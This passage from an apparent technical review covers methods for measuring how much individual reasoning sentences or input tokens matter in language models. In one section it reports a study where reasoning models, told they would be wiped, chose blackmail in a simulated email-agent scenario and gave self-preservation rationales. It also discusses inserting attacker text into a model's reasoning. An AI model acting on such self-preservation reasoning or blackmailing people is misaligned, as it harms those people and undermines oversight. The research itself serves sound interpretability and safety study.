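3. Drop the continuations in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median for originals and their replacements.
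4. Let the model continue 100 times with $S_i$ in place, and compare the final answers.

The score is called counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

$A'$ is the final answer after a replacement, $A$ is the final answer with $S_i$ kept, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the measure of distance that Sridhar and colleagues used for missingness bias, and it is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution.

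Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and ten maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, averaging 144 sentences. One problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model at first worked towards 20, because each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the correct answer is 19. Sentence 13 was a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply there. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

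For example, suppose that 80 per cent of continuations with sentence 13 end in 19 and the rest in 20, while 30 per cent of those with a different sentence end in 19 and the rest in 20. The formula then gives an importance of $0.3 \log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 \log(0.7/0.2)$, or 0.58.

Across the 20 chains, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. The forced-answer method had ranked calculations highest.

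The formula gives the size of a change but not its direction, and it also rises when probability moves from one wrong answer to another. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, therefore prefer a signed score, which they call the advantage. With $a$ for the answer that the model originally gave,

$$\text{advantage}(S_i) = P(a \mid S_1, \dots, S_i) - P(a \mid S_1, \dots, S_{i-1})$$

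In one of their examples, a model working on a geometry problem twice writes that it may have made an error. The first time, the probability of its eventual answer does not change. The second time, it identifies the coordinates of one point as the possible error, and the probability rises from about 52 to 94 per cent.

### Sentences that the context forces

Some sentences are almost inevitable given what comes before. If a chain of thought has just set up $3 \times 4$, nearly every continuation will state the result, 12. Suppose 97 of 100 do. Step 3 then leaves three continuations, which are too few to estimate a distribution of answers. They are also unusual, because in each one the model either made a mistake or changed course. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations differ from the original. Calculations were this predictable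 more often than plans or expressions of doubt.

The advantage avoids the shortage by counting every continuation, including those that restate the original sentence. But this shrinks the score. If a share $q$ of continuations restate $S_i$ and have the same chance of reaching the answer as the original, then

$$\text{advantage}(S_i) = (1 - q)\,\bigl[P(a \mid S_i) - P(a \mid \text{a different sentence})\bigr]$$

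where both probabilities also depend on the earlier sentences. The same factor kept the score of "hot" in "hot air balloons" close to zero when BERT filled the gap. With $q = 0.97$, no sentence can have an advantage above 0.03.

Du and colleagues defend this result. They describe a model that evaluates a logical expression and would reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model was going to write it anyway. Advantage is a sensible measure of whether a sentence changed the model's course, but it does not measure what would happen without the sentence's content. The filtered score is meant to estimate that, though with more noise.

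### Ideas that come back

*Thought Branches* uses resampling to test whether the reasons a model gives for a decision affect the decision. In its main scenario, an AI system that handles a company's email learns that it will be wiped at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models (two Qwen models, one based on Llama, and DeepSeek-R1). They collected 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each model and resampled every sentence 100 times. Many of these chains contain statements like "My primary goal is survival", which suggest that the motive is self-preservation.

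Replacing such a statement once may achieve little, because the model can write the same thing two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience. They resample from its position and search the new text for the closest match. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from there, and so on until the idea no longer appears. The resilience is the number of rounds that the idea survives. They also compute a stricter importance score that uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

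$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

The ordinary score was about equally high for every type of sentence. With the stricter score, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out, while statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Self-preservation was also the least resilient type in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are mostly rationalisations of a decision with other causes. They do not conclude that the models lack a drive for self-preservation, since such a drive could influence a decision without appearing in the text.

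The ordinary score selects continuations by their first new sentence. Everything after that sentence depends only on the text so far, so selecting continuations that begin with a given sentence produces the same distribution of answers as pasting that sentence in. Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it therefore makes no difference to the ordinary score. It can matter for the stricter score, which also selects by what the model writes later, because that later text can depend on the answer the continuation is already leading to.

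Suppose 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail, and the model always states a plan before it blackmails anyone. Keeping only the continuations without a plan leaves the 40 that don't end in blackmail, so the blackmail rate falls to zero even if the sentence under test had no influence on the decision. Planning sentences may therefore score high partly because they describe what the model is about to do. The finding about self-preservation is more secure, because this selection would probably have raised its score.

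### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also compared on-policy and off-policy edits. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, or whistleblowing in a second scenario. Each sentence introduced an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern, a pause or a question. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in other contexts. For the on-policy edits, they let the model continue from the chosen point many times and picked sentences with the intended meaning. They made the edits at the five most important positions in each chain.

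Off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

The table shows what happened in the text right after each insertion. "Acknowledged" means the model responded to the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
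|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but it changed its immediate plan only slightly more often in response to them. Most of the difference came from sentences that the model acknowledged without changing its plan, so these figures support the view less strongly than the effects on the final decision do.

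In maths problems the pattern partly reversed. Resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3 per cent of cases, compared with 9.2 per cent for handwritten ones, so sentences the model could have written do not always have more influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a comment on strategy does.

Resampled and handwritten sentences also differ in more than their source. One of the handwritten doubts was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One of the resampled ones was "However, that's speculative", which followed a far-fetched idea about getting hold of the executive's passcode. Both express doubt, but the second rejects a particular idea, and a model is likely to write it only when that idea is weak. Selecting sentences by meaning can therefore also select for relevance and detail. Resampling can also supply a doubt only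 where the model sometimes expresses one, and the model's decision may be less settled at those points. A fairer comparison would use a handwritten sentence with equally specific content at the same position.

Macar and colleagues also tried writing sentences more carefully, using an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities. The agent's sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. This suggests that making the words probable is not enough, although it doesn't rule out a difference in relevance.

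### A bad test or a model that corrects odd text

Macar and colleagues think that artificial edits can understate the influence of reasoning because the edits trigger error correction. But a model that ignores an odd sentence in a test may be doing what it would do in use. Handwritten sentences are a good way to test whether a model will follow text that an attacker inserts into its reasoning, which developers need to know. They are poorly suited to measuring what the model's own doubts contribute, because if the model dismisses a handwritten doubt as out of place, that doubt doesn't have the effect that the model's own would.

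It would help to know whether models depart from such text because someone else wrote it or because it conflicts with their usual answers. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between options such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reply. When the inserted text was written as reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual answer 48.6 per cent of the time. In about half of those cases, it later identified the inserted text as its own.

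Having a different model rephrase the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much better at recognising it as foreign, but had little consistent effect on how often they returned to their usual answer. That depended more on whether the text argued against this answer. This dependence is partly built into the measure, since a model that ignored all inserted text would return to its usual answer whenever the text opposed it. The result for rephrasing is more informative because it suggests that much of the resistance is ordinary disagreement rather than a reaction to unfamiliar wording, though Wang and colleagues note that they cannot fully separate the two from behaviour alone.

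Other models seem worse at noticing edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open reasoning models that someone might have edited their reasoning. The models then told edited from unedited chains only slightly better than chance, and did no better on their own reasoning than on another model's. Models tend to answer yes to questions about tampering (*Sleight of Word Benchmark*, 2026), but always answering yes would have scored only 50 per cent here because half the chains were unedited. When told that one step had changed and asked which, the models almost never found a deleted or paraphrased step on a set of exam questions. They found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time.

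These models therefore detected out-of-place content much more readily than wording that was not their own. This suggests that being off-policy matters less in itself than fitting badly with the surrounding reasoning. Handwritten edits could still be a problem, because strange text can change a model's output even when the model can't report that anything is wrong.

An edit can also have no effect because it comes too late. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that models typically settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning, often in a single step, and that later steps don't change its probability. Even a natural replacement would then have no effect. An experimenter who inserts only handwritten sentences can't tell this from error correction, but can check by resampling sentences at the same positions.

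### Transplanting reasoning from a hinted prompt

Resampling can also trace the influence of something the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

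They then moved the beginning of this chain into a prompt with the same question but no hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first sentence, the first two, and so on. The longer the transplanted text, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint had nudged many small steps instead of causing one decisive error. Hinted chains also contained the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30 per cent less often. (They used a related form of resampling to study hiring decisions in which only the name on a résumé changed.)

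Some of the increase would probably occur without any hint. Every chosen chain ended in the hinted answer, and the closer a chain gets to its conclusion, the more a model continuing it will tend to reach the same answer. A comparison with chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the increase was due to the hint.

Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt and got a different result. They asked a small Qwen model to judge 100 everyday moral disputes. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its chains of thought contained at least one step that clearly shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. With a hint, only 15 per cent did, because the hint had often settled the answer before the reasoning began. The two findings are compatible, since reasoning written with a hint can change a model's answer when the hint isn't in the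 prompt but adds little when it is.

### Removing steps instead of rewriting them

Resampling is expensive. A chain of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a much cheaper method, AttriCoT, which generates no new text. It removes one step at a time, runs the model on what remains, and records how probable the later steps still are, word for word. For a later step $y_t$ with $|y_t|$ tokens, the measure is the average log-probability per token:

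$$s_t = \frac{1}{|y_t|} \sum_{j} \log P(y_{t,j} \mid \text{the remaining text before it})$$

AttriCoT then fits a linear model to these values, with a coefficient for the effect of each earlier step on each later one. It also treats each sentence of the prompt as a step. Each run scores all the later steps at once, so a chain of 144 sentences with a short prompt needs only about 150 runs.

When AttriCoT removes each step just once and uses no penalty on the coefficients, the linear model fits exactly, and each coefficient is a leave-one-out score. The method can therefore miss an intermediate result that the chain states twice, as leave-one-out missed the repeated "superb". Wei and colleagues also tried adding an equal number of runs with two steps removed, but this improved the results only slightly.

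To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked steps, up to 20 per cent of the preceding text, and measured how far the log-probability of a later step fell. They did this for four reasoning models on five datasets. In 19 of the 20 combinations, removing the steps AttriCoT ranked highest produced a larger fall than removing those ranked highest by its closest competitor, a method from *Thought Anchors* that masks one sentence at a time and measures how the predictions for later tokens change. The test is partly circular, as comprehensiveness was for LIME. They did not compare AttriCoT with resampling.

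Removal also differs from resampling in what it measures. It captures only what a sentence adds when all the others stay, while resampling also counts the effect of the later sentences that the sentence leads to. In the hexadecimal problem, removing sentence 13 leaves the decimal conversion that follows it in place, so the model would probably still answer 19. Resampling from sentence 13 removes the conversion too, unless the model generates it again. Removal may suit someone asking why the model wrote "19" at the end, but explaining why the model got the problem right requires resampling.

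Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with a related kind of removal, in which they blocked attention to one sentence and measured the effect on each later one. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention makes the model process off-distribution information, which is the problem resampling was meant to avoid.

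### Sentences that the model would never write

On-policy resampling can only test the effects of text that a model sometimes writes. If a model never writes about asking a human for permission in 10,000 continuations, resampling cannot show what it would do after writing a sentence about it. A developer might want to know this before training the model to write such sentences. Two models may also be indistinguishable in everything they write, like the models that sorted hospital letters, and then only an off-policy edit can reveal a difference between them.

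The method also requires restarting the model from the middle of its own reasoning, which Napa and colleagues point out the leading closed models don't allow. Users of those models can change the prompt, but the idea of on-policy text is harder to apply to prompts. A person wrote the film review, so whether the model would have written "really" instead of "not" has little to do with how natural the altered review is. For prompts, an experimenter has to measure how unusual the altered text is for the model.

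## How unfamiliar altered inputs are to language models

Readers can see that "The film not bad" lacks a word, but that doesn't show whether the sentence is unfamiliar to a language model or makes it respond badly. Researchers have investigated this by checking whether models behave sensibly on damaged text and by measuring the probability the models assign to it.

### Removing words until people see nonsense

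Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning of this problem in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that contributes least to the model's confidence, rescoring the remaining words each time, for as long as the prediction stays the same. The words left should be the ones the prediction depends on.

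In one example, the model read a passage saying that Tesla spent $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV on experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The model gave the same answer to the original and reduced versions of each example, but people were usually much less accurate on the reduced ones.

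| Task | Average length after reduction | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 2.3 words | 81% | 32% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (yes) | 1.5 words | 76% | 28% |
| The same task (neither follows nor contradicts) | 1.5 words | 55% | 53% |
| The same task (contradicts) | 1.5 words | 76% | 61% |
| Questions about an image | 2.3 words | 76% | 41% |

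(The lengths are averages for each whole task, and the figures for passages are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers.)

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for being confident on normal examples but never teaches it to be unsure about nonsense. In one example, a passage described where two American football teams had practised. Deleting "Broncos" from a question about one team made it unanswerable, but the model's confidence hardly changed. After the researchers fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about reduced texts, the average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary examples.

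But input reduction exaggerates the problem, because it searches for fragments that leave the prediction unchanged and so finds unusually misleading ones. The passage also stayed complete, and a model can often guess what somebody would ask about a short passage, so "did" may have contributed almost nothing to the answer.

These models predate BERT, and there is little comparable work on recent ones. Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, shortened 60 prompts for two open models and got outputs similar in meaning to those from the full prompts. But they had a language model rewrite the prompts concisely, so their results are weak evidence about how models respond to strange text.

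### Using the model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, which provides a measure of unfamiliarity. The usual version is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A high value means that the model did not expect the text. Perplexity, another common measure, is $e$ raised to this power.

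Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used negative log-likelihood to compare replacement methods. They studied the public instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and a version they fine-tuned to classify the texts in each dataset. For each version, they computed the negative log-likelihood of 200 original texts and set a threshold at the 99th percentile. They then replaced the 10 to 50 per cent of tokens that an attribution method had scored highest and counted how many altered texts exceeded the threshold.

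They tried the standard replacements and also editors, which are language models trained to fill gaps with fluent text. The ranges below cover six attribution methods.

| Replacement method | Instruction-tuned, film reviews | Instruction-tuned, news | Fine-tuned, film reviews | Fine-tuned, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–84% | 12–75% | 0–2% | 2–9% |
| Mask or unknown-word token | 93–100% | 86–100% | 0–3% | 1–5% |
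| Blocked attention | 63–81% | 51–79% | 0% | 1–5% |
| Trained editors | 1–11% | 5–8% | 0–2% | 1–4% |

The standard edits often produced text that was very improbable under the instruction-tuned model, while the editors rarely did. The results for deletion varied widely with the choice of words. On film reviews, deletion pushed 20 per cent of texts past the threshold when words were chosen by the size of the gradient, and 84 per cent when they were chosen by the gradient multiplied by the word's embedding.

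The figures for mask tokens are high partly because a model trained on ordinary text gives these tokens very low probability, so each one raises the average by itself. Suppose a 20-token review has an average of 4, and each mask token has a value of 20. Replacing two typical tokens with masks raises the average to 5.6, even if the model predicts every other word as well as before. Blocking attention also produces high figures, although it leaves the text unchanged, so the measure reflects more than odd wording.

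The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign that it is more resilient to damaged text, but they also cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect such changes. A model that has become worse at predicting text may assign low probability to the originals too, which would make the altered versions look less unusual by comparison. Hase and colleagues measured accuracy instead and found that fine-tuned classifiers often performed poorly on text with gaps.

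### Counting the edits needed to flip a label

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh built the editors for a new test of attribution methods. It works as follows:

1. The model classifies a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens.
2. Masks replace the top 10 per cent of tokens.
3. An editor fills the masks, with instructions to write a text that has the model's second-choice label.
4. If the model's prediction doesn't flip, the share of masked tokens rises by 10 percentage points, up to 50 per cent.

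The best attribution method is the one that flips the prediction with the fewest masked tokens, because it identifies the words the prediction depends on. With one editor, flipping the fine-tuned model's ratings of film reviews required masking an average of 33.5 per cent of tokens when they were chosen by gradient size, 35.5 per cent by leave-one-out, 44.1 per cent by KernelSHAP and 44.6 per cent at random. KernelSHAP was therefore hardly better than chance. These averages count texts that never flipped as 50 per cent, which narrows the differences. For the instruction-tuned model, the same four figures were all between 40 and 45 per cent, and no attribution method consistently beat random choice on news.

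Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also repeated the ranking of attribution methods with each of seven replacement methods, three of which were editors. For the fine-tuned model, all seven gave similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned model, only the three editors gave similar rankings, while the rankings from deletion, mask tokens, unknown-word tokens and blocked attention correlated poorly. They think this is probably because those four methods produce unfamiliar inputs.

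The pattern fits that explanation, because the disagreement appeared only in the model for which the edits were improbable. But the editors share a training method and all edit toward the other label, so we would expect some agreement among them. An editor's words, like BERT's replacements, also add their own meaning, so a strong word like "terrible" can flip a prediction even when it replaces an unimportant one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the model.

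### Improbable text that models can use

A threshold on likelihood is useful only if models handle improbable text worse, and on average they seem to. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the form of factual statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation. They then trained classifiers, called probes, to separate true statements from false ones using the internal states of ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probes became less accurate as the statements' perplexity rose, even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. For one family of models with public training data, perplexity was closely related to how often the statements' phrases occurred in that data.

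Likelihood is still an unreliable test of a single input, because the relationship is only an average one. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings that look like gibberish to people but that two small models could translate back into a given sentence. They then asked other models questions about the content. GPT-4o answered 98 per cent correctly from the natural text, 88 per cent from the gibberish and 61 per cent from the original words in random order with symbols added. On simple maths problems, the figures were 95, 53 and 25 per cent. No ordinary writer would produce either kind of altered text, yet GPT-4o extracted far more from the gibberish than from the shuffled words.

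Text can also become stranger without becoming harder for models to read. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words and asked models to find lines missing from a document. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst at moderate rates of insertion and partly recovered when a space separated every letter. The other models tested did not show this clear pattern. Tong and colleagues suggest that models can read whole words or single letters but have trouble with an irregular mixture.

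Conversely, a model can fail on text it finds highly probable. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts one long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model fails to predict correctly. Because perplexity is an average, it can also hide one odd spot in a long text, such as a place where words are missing. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) could predict models' errors from the likelihood of individual input tokens. The likelihood of particular stretches of text was more useful for larger models, while overall patterns helped more with smaller ones.

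### Damaged text and larger models

Few studies measure how unfamiliar the standard attribution edits are to large recent models. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about whether models still answer correctly when given damaged input, and none of it covers the strongest models of late 2026.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, the closest match to attribution, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts, or added irrelevant sentences, and tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One damaged science question read "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" The original asked which skin surface produces the most heat when rubbed, and the answer choices, including "dry palms", stayed intact. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting words or replacing them with words like "the" and "of" did the most harm, misspelling did less,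 and adding irrelevant sentences did the least.

Garg and Beck also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. The classifiers distinguished damaged prompts from intact ones almost perfectly, even in early layers, although the models still answered many of the damaged prompts correctly. Predicting which damaged prompts would get wrong answers was harder. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, classifiers that used the first layer scored 0.78 on average for predicting wrong answers, compared with about 0.96 to 1.00 for detecting damage.

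They found the same in a network of 4 million parameters that they had trained only on undamaged number sequences. When zeros replaced 10 per cent of the numbers, it still predicted the next number correctly 95 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67 per cent with 30 per cent replaced and to 23 per cent with half replaced. Sarpong and Commey call a model's behaviour on inputs far from its training data "extrapolation, not interpretation". This network extrapolated well only when the damage was light, which suggests that leave-one-out carries less risk than methods like LIME that remove many parts at once.

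Small amounts of damage to a text can still make much larger models less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in 10 per cent of the words in four sets of questions, to imitate hitting a neighbouring key by mistake. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent. With reasoning mode on, it fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent. A model with 70 billion parameters was also affected, though less than smaller ones. Adding fillers like "um" made almost no difference to the four open models in the main experiment.

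Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to typos splitting familiar words into unusual fragments. Deleting a whole word doesn't do this, so the figures can't be applied directly to attribution. They also found that damaged numbers were the main cause of failure on maths problems. A reader can often work out a misspelt word, but not a damaged number that appears only once. Some of the lost accuracy is therefore due to lost information rather than a poor response to strange text.

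Accuracy is also too coarse a measure for attribution. Deleting "was" from the film review left the label correct, so a study that measured only accuracy would count the model as unaffected. Leave-one-out still gave "was" a score of 0.10.

More capable models may be better at repairing altered text, which would make them less likely to give arbitrary answers when a word is missing. But they may also infer the missing word, as BERT did with "hot" in "hot air balloons", and then deleting it does not remove the information. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that language models recover the meaning of words with scrambled letters gradually, from layer to layer, though less completely when the scrambling is severe. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash could largely reconstruct news passages with up to 30 per cent of their characters deleted.

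### Noise that leaves the prediction unchanged

An experimenter can also disturb a word slightly instead of removing it. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that encodes it. Too much noise causes the same problem as unfamiliar text. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of how models switch languages, noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases.

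Noiser therefore limits the noise. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and $n$ a list of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For each token, the method searches for $k_i$, the largest multiple of $n$ that it can add to $e_i$ without changing the model's predicted next token. It takes the smallest of these, $k_{\min}$, adds that amount of noise to one token at a time, and records the fall in the probability of the original prediction:

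$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } e_i + k_{\min}\, n \text{ in place of } e_i)$$

For the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", the model predicts "basketball". Suppose up to 0.3 of noise (an invented figure) can be added to "James" before the prediction changes, and more can be added to any other token. Each token then gets noise of 0.3, one at a time.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested this on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness as the logarithm of a method's score relative to random attribution, so 0 means no better than random. On factual prompts like the one about basketball, Noiser averaged 1.81, and the best of nine other methods averaged 0.59. Noiser also had the highest average on the other two tasks. However, the measure randomly blanks out parts of the embeddings in proportion to the attribution scores, which makes it more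 similar to Noiser than to a test that removes whole words. In a different test, a larger model correctly guessed the original prediction from the top-scored half of the words 51 per cent of the time with leave-one-out and 45 per cent with Noiser.

Limiting the noise helped, since unlimited noise averaged only 1.09. But the improvement may not come from keeping the prediction unchanged. Simply scaling the noise to a standard length averaged 1.72 and did better than $k_{\min}$ on both Gemma models.

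An unchanged prediction is poor evidence for Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' claim that their limit keeps inputs familiar to the model. In input reduction, the prediction also stayed the same when only the word "did" remained of the question. Moreover, an embedding with added noise doesn't correspond to any token, so no text could produce it. The noise may well be small enough to cause little trouble, but one would have to measure this separately.

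Small noise also answers a different question from removal. It measures how sensitive the output is to a slight change in a token, not what the model would do without it. For very small noise, the score is approximately

$$a_i \approx -k\, g_i \cdot n - \tfrac{k^2}{2}\, n^{\top} H_i\, n$$

where $k$ is the amount of noise, $g_i$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the token's embedding and $H_i$ is the table of second derivatives. The first term is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero over many draws of the noise. What remains depends on how sharply the output curves around the original embedding. Noiser uses ten draws, so some of the first term may survive by chance.

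A classifier might label "The film was not bad" positive with such high confidence that slight noise on "not" changes nothing, yet label it negative when the word is removed. Noiser would then give "not" a score near zero, while leave-one-out would give it a high one. Noiser's score could be useful for judging how stable the classification is, but finding out whether the classification depended on "not" requires removing or replacing the word.

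## How much the replacement method changes the result

The choice of replacement method sometimes makes little difference. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered as survey respondents described by a set of attributes. Deleting the three top-ranked attributes changed 52.9 per cent of its answers, and marking them "not recorded" changed 54.3 per cent. Identical repeated calls differed in about 29.5 per cent of cases, so much of this change may be random variation. The two edits may have had similar effects because a profile with three entries missing still looks like a profile.

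Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) report results at the other extreme in *OmniTrace*, a study of models that read text, images, audio and video. They hid one randomly chosen text passage and measured the fall in the log-probability of the model's answer. The fall was 0.03 per token when they replaced the passage with blank tokens. It was 1.70 when they gave every token in the passage the same average embedding, whichever passage they hid. With blank tokens, even hiding the passage that their method ranked highest lowered the log-probability by only 0.15 to 0.31, depending on the model. They rejected the average embedding for text because it measured the damage done by the replacement rather than the role of the passage. For audio and video, the two replacements gave similar results.

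### ICE

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared two replacement methods across seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used four English tasks: rating sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), rating full film reviews (IMDB), judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) and sorting news by topic (AG News). In each text, they kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores. They then either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, excluding tokens that point to a particular label.

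Their retention score measures how much of the original prediction survives. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for that prediction on the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score when only the highlighted tokens $r$ remain, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score when the prompt contains no text to classify:

$$\text{retention}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

A retention of 1 means the highlighted tokens preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. ICE then draws 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and computes the retention of each. The win rate is the share of random sets that the highlighted set beats, so an attribution that picked tokens at random would score about 50 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty call an attribution faithful if its win rate is above 60 per cent, weakly faithful from 55 to 60, near-random from 50 to 55, and "anti-faithful"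 below 50.

In one example, a model rates the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| | Deletion | Borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
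| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 (92%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Basu and Chakraborty call the second result only weakly faithful, though 68 per cent counts as faithful on their own scale. Their experiment also compares two kinds of strange text. They present borrowed tokens as an in-distribution alternative to deletion, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive".

The table below gives the win rates for attention, in per cent, first with deletion and then with borrowed tokens.

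| Model | Film sentences | Full film reviews | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
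| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

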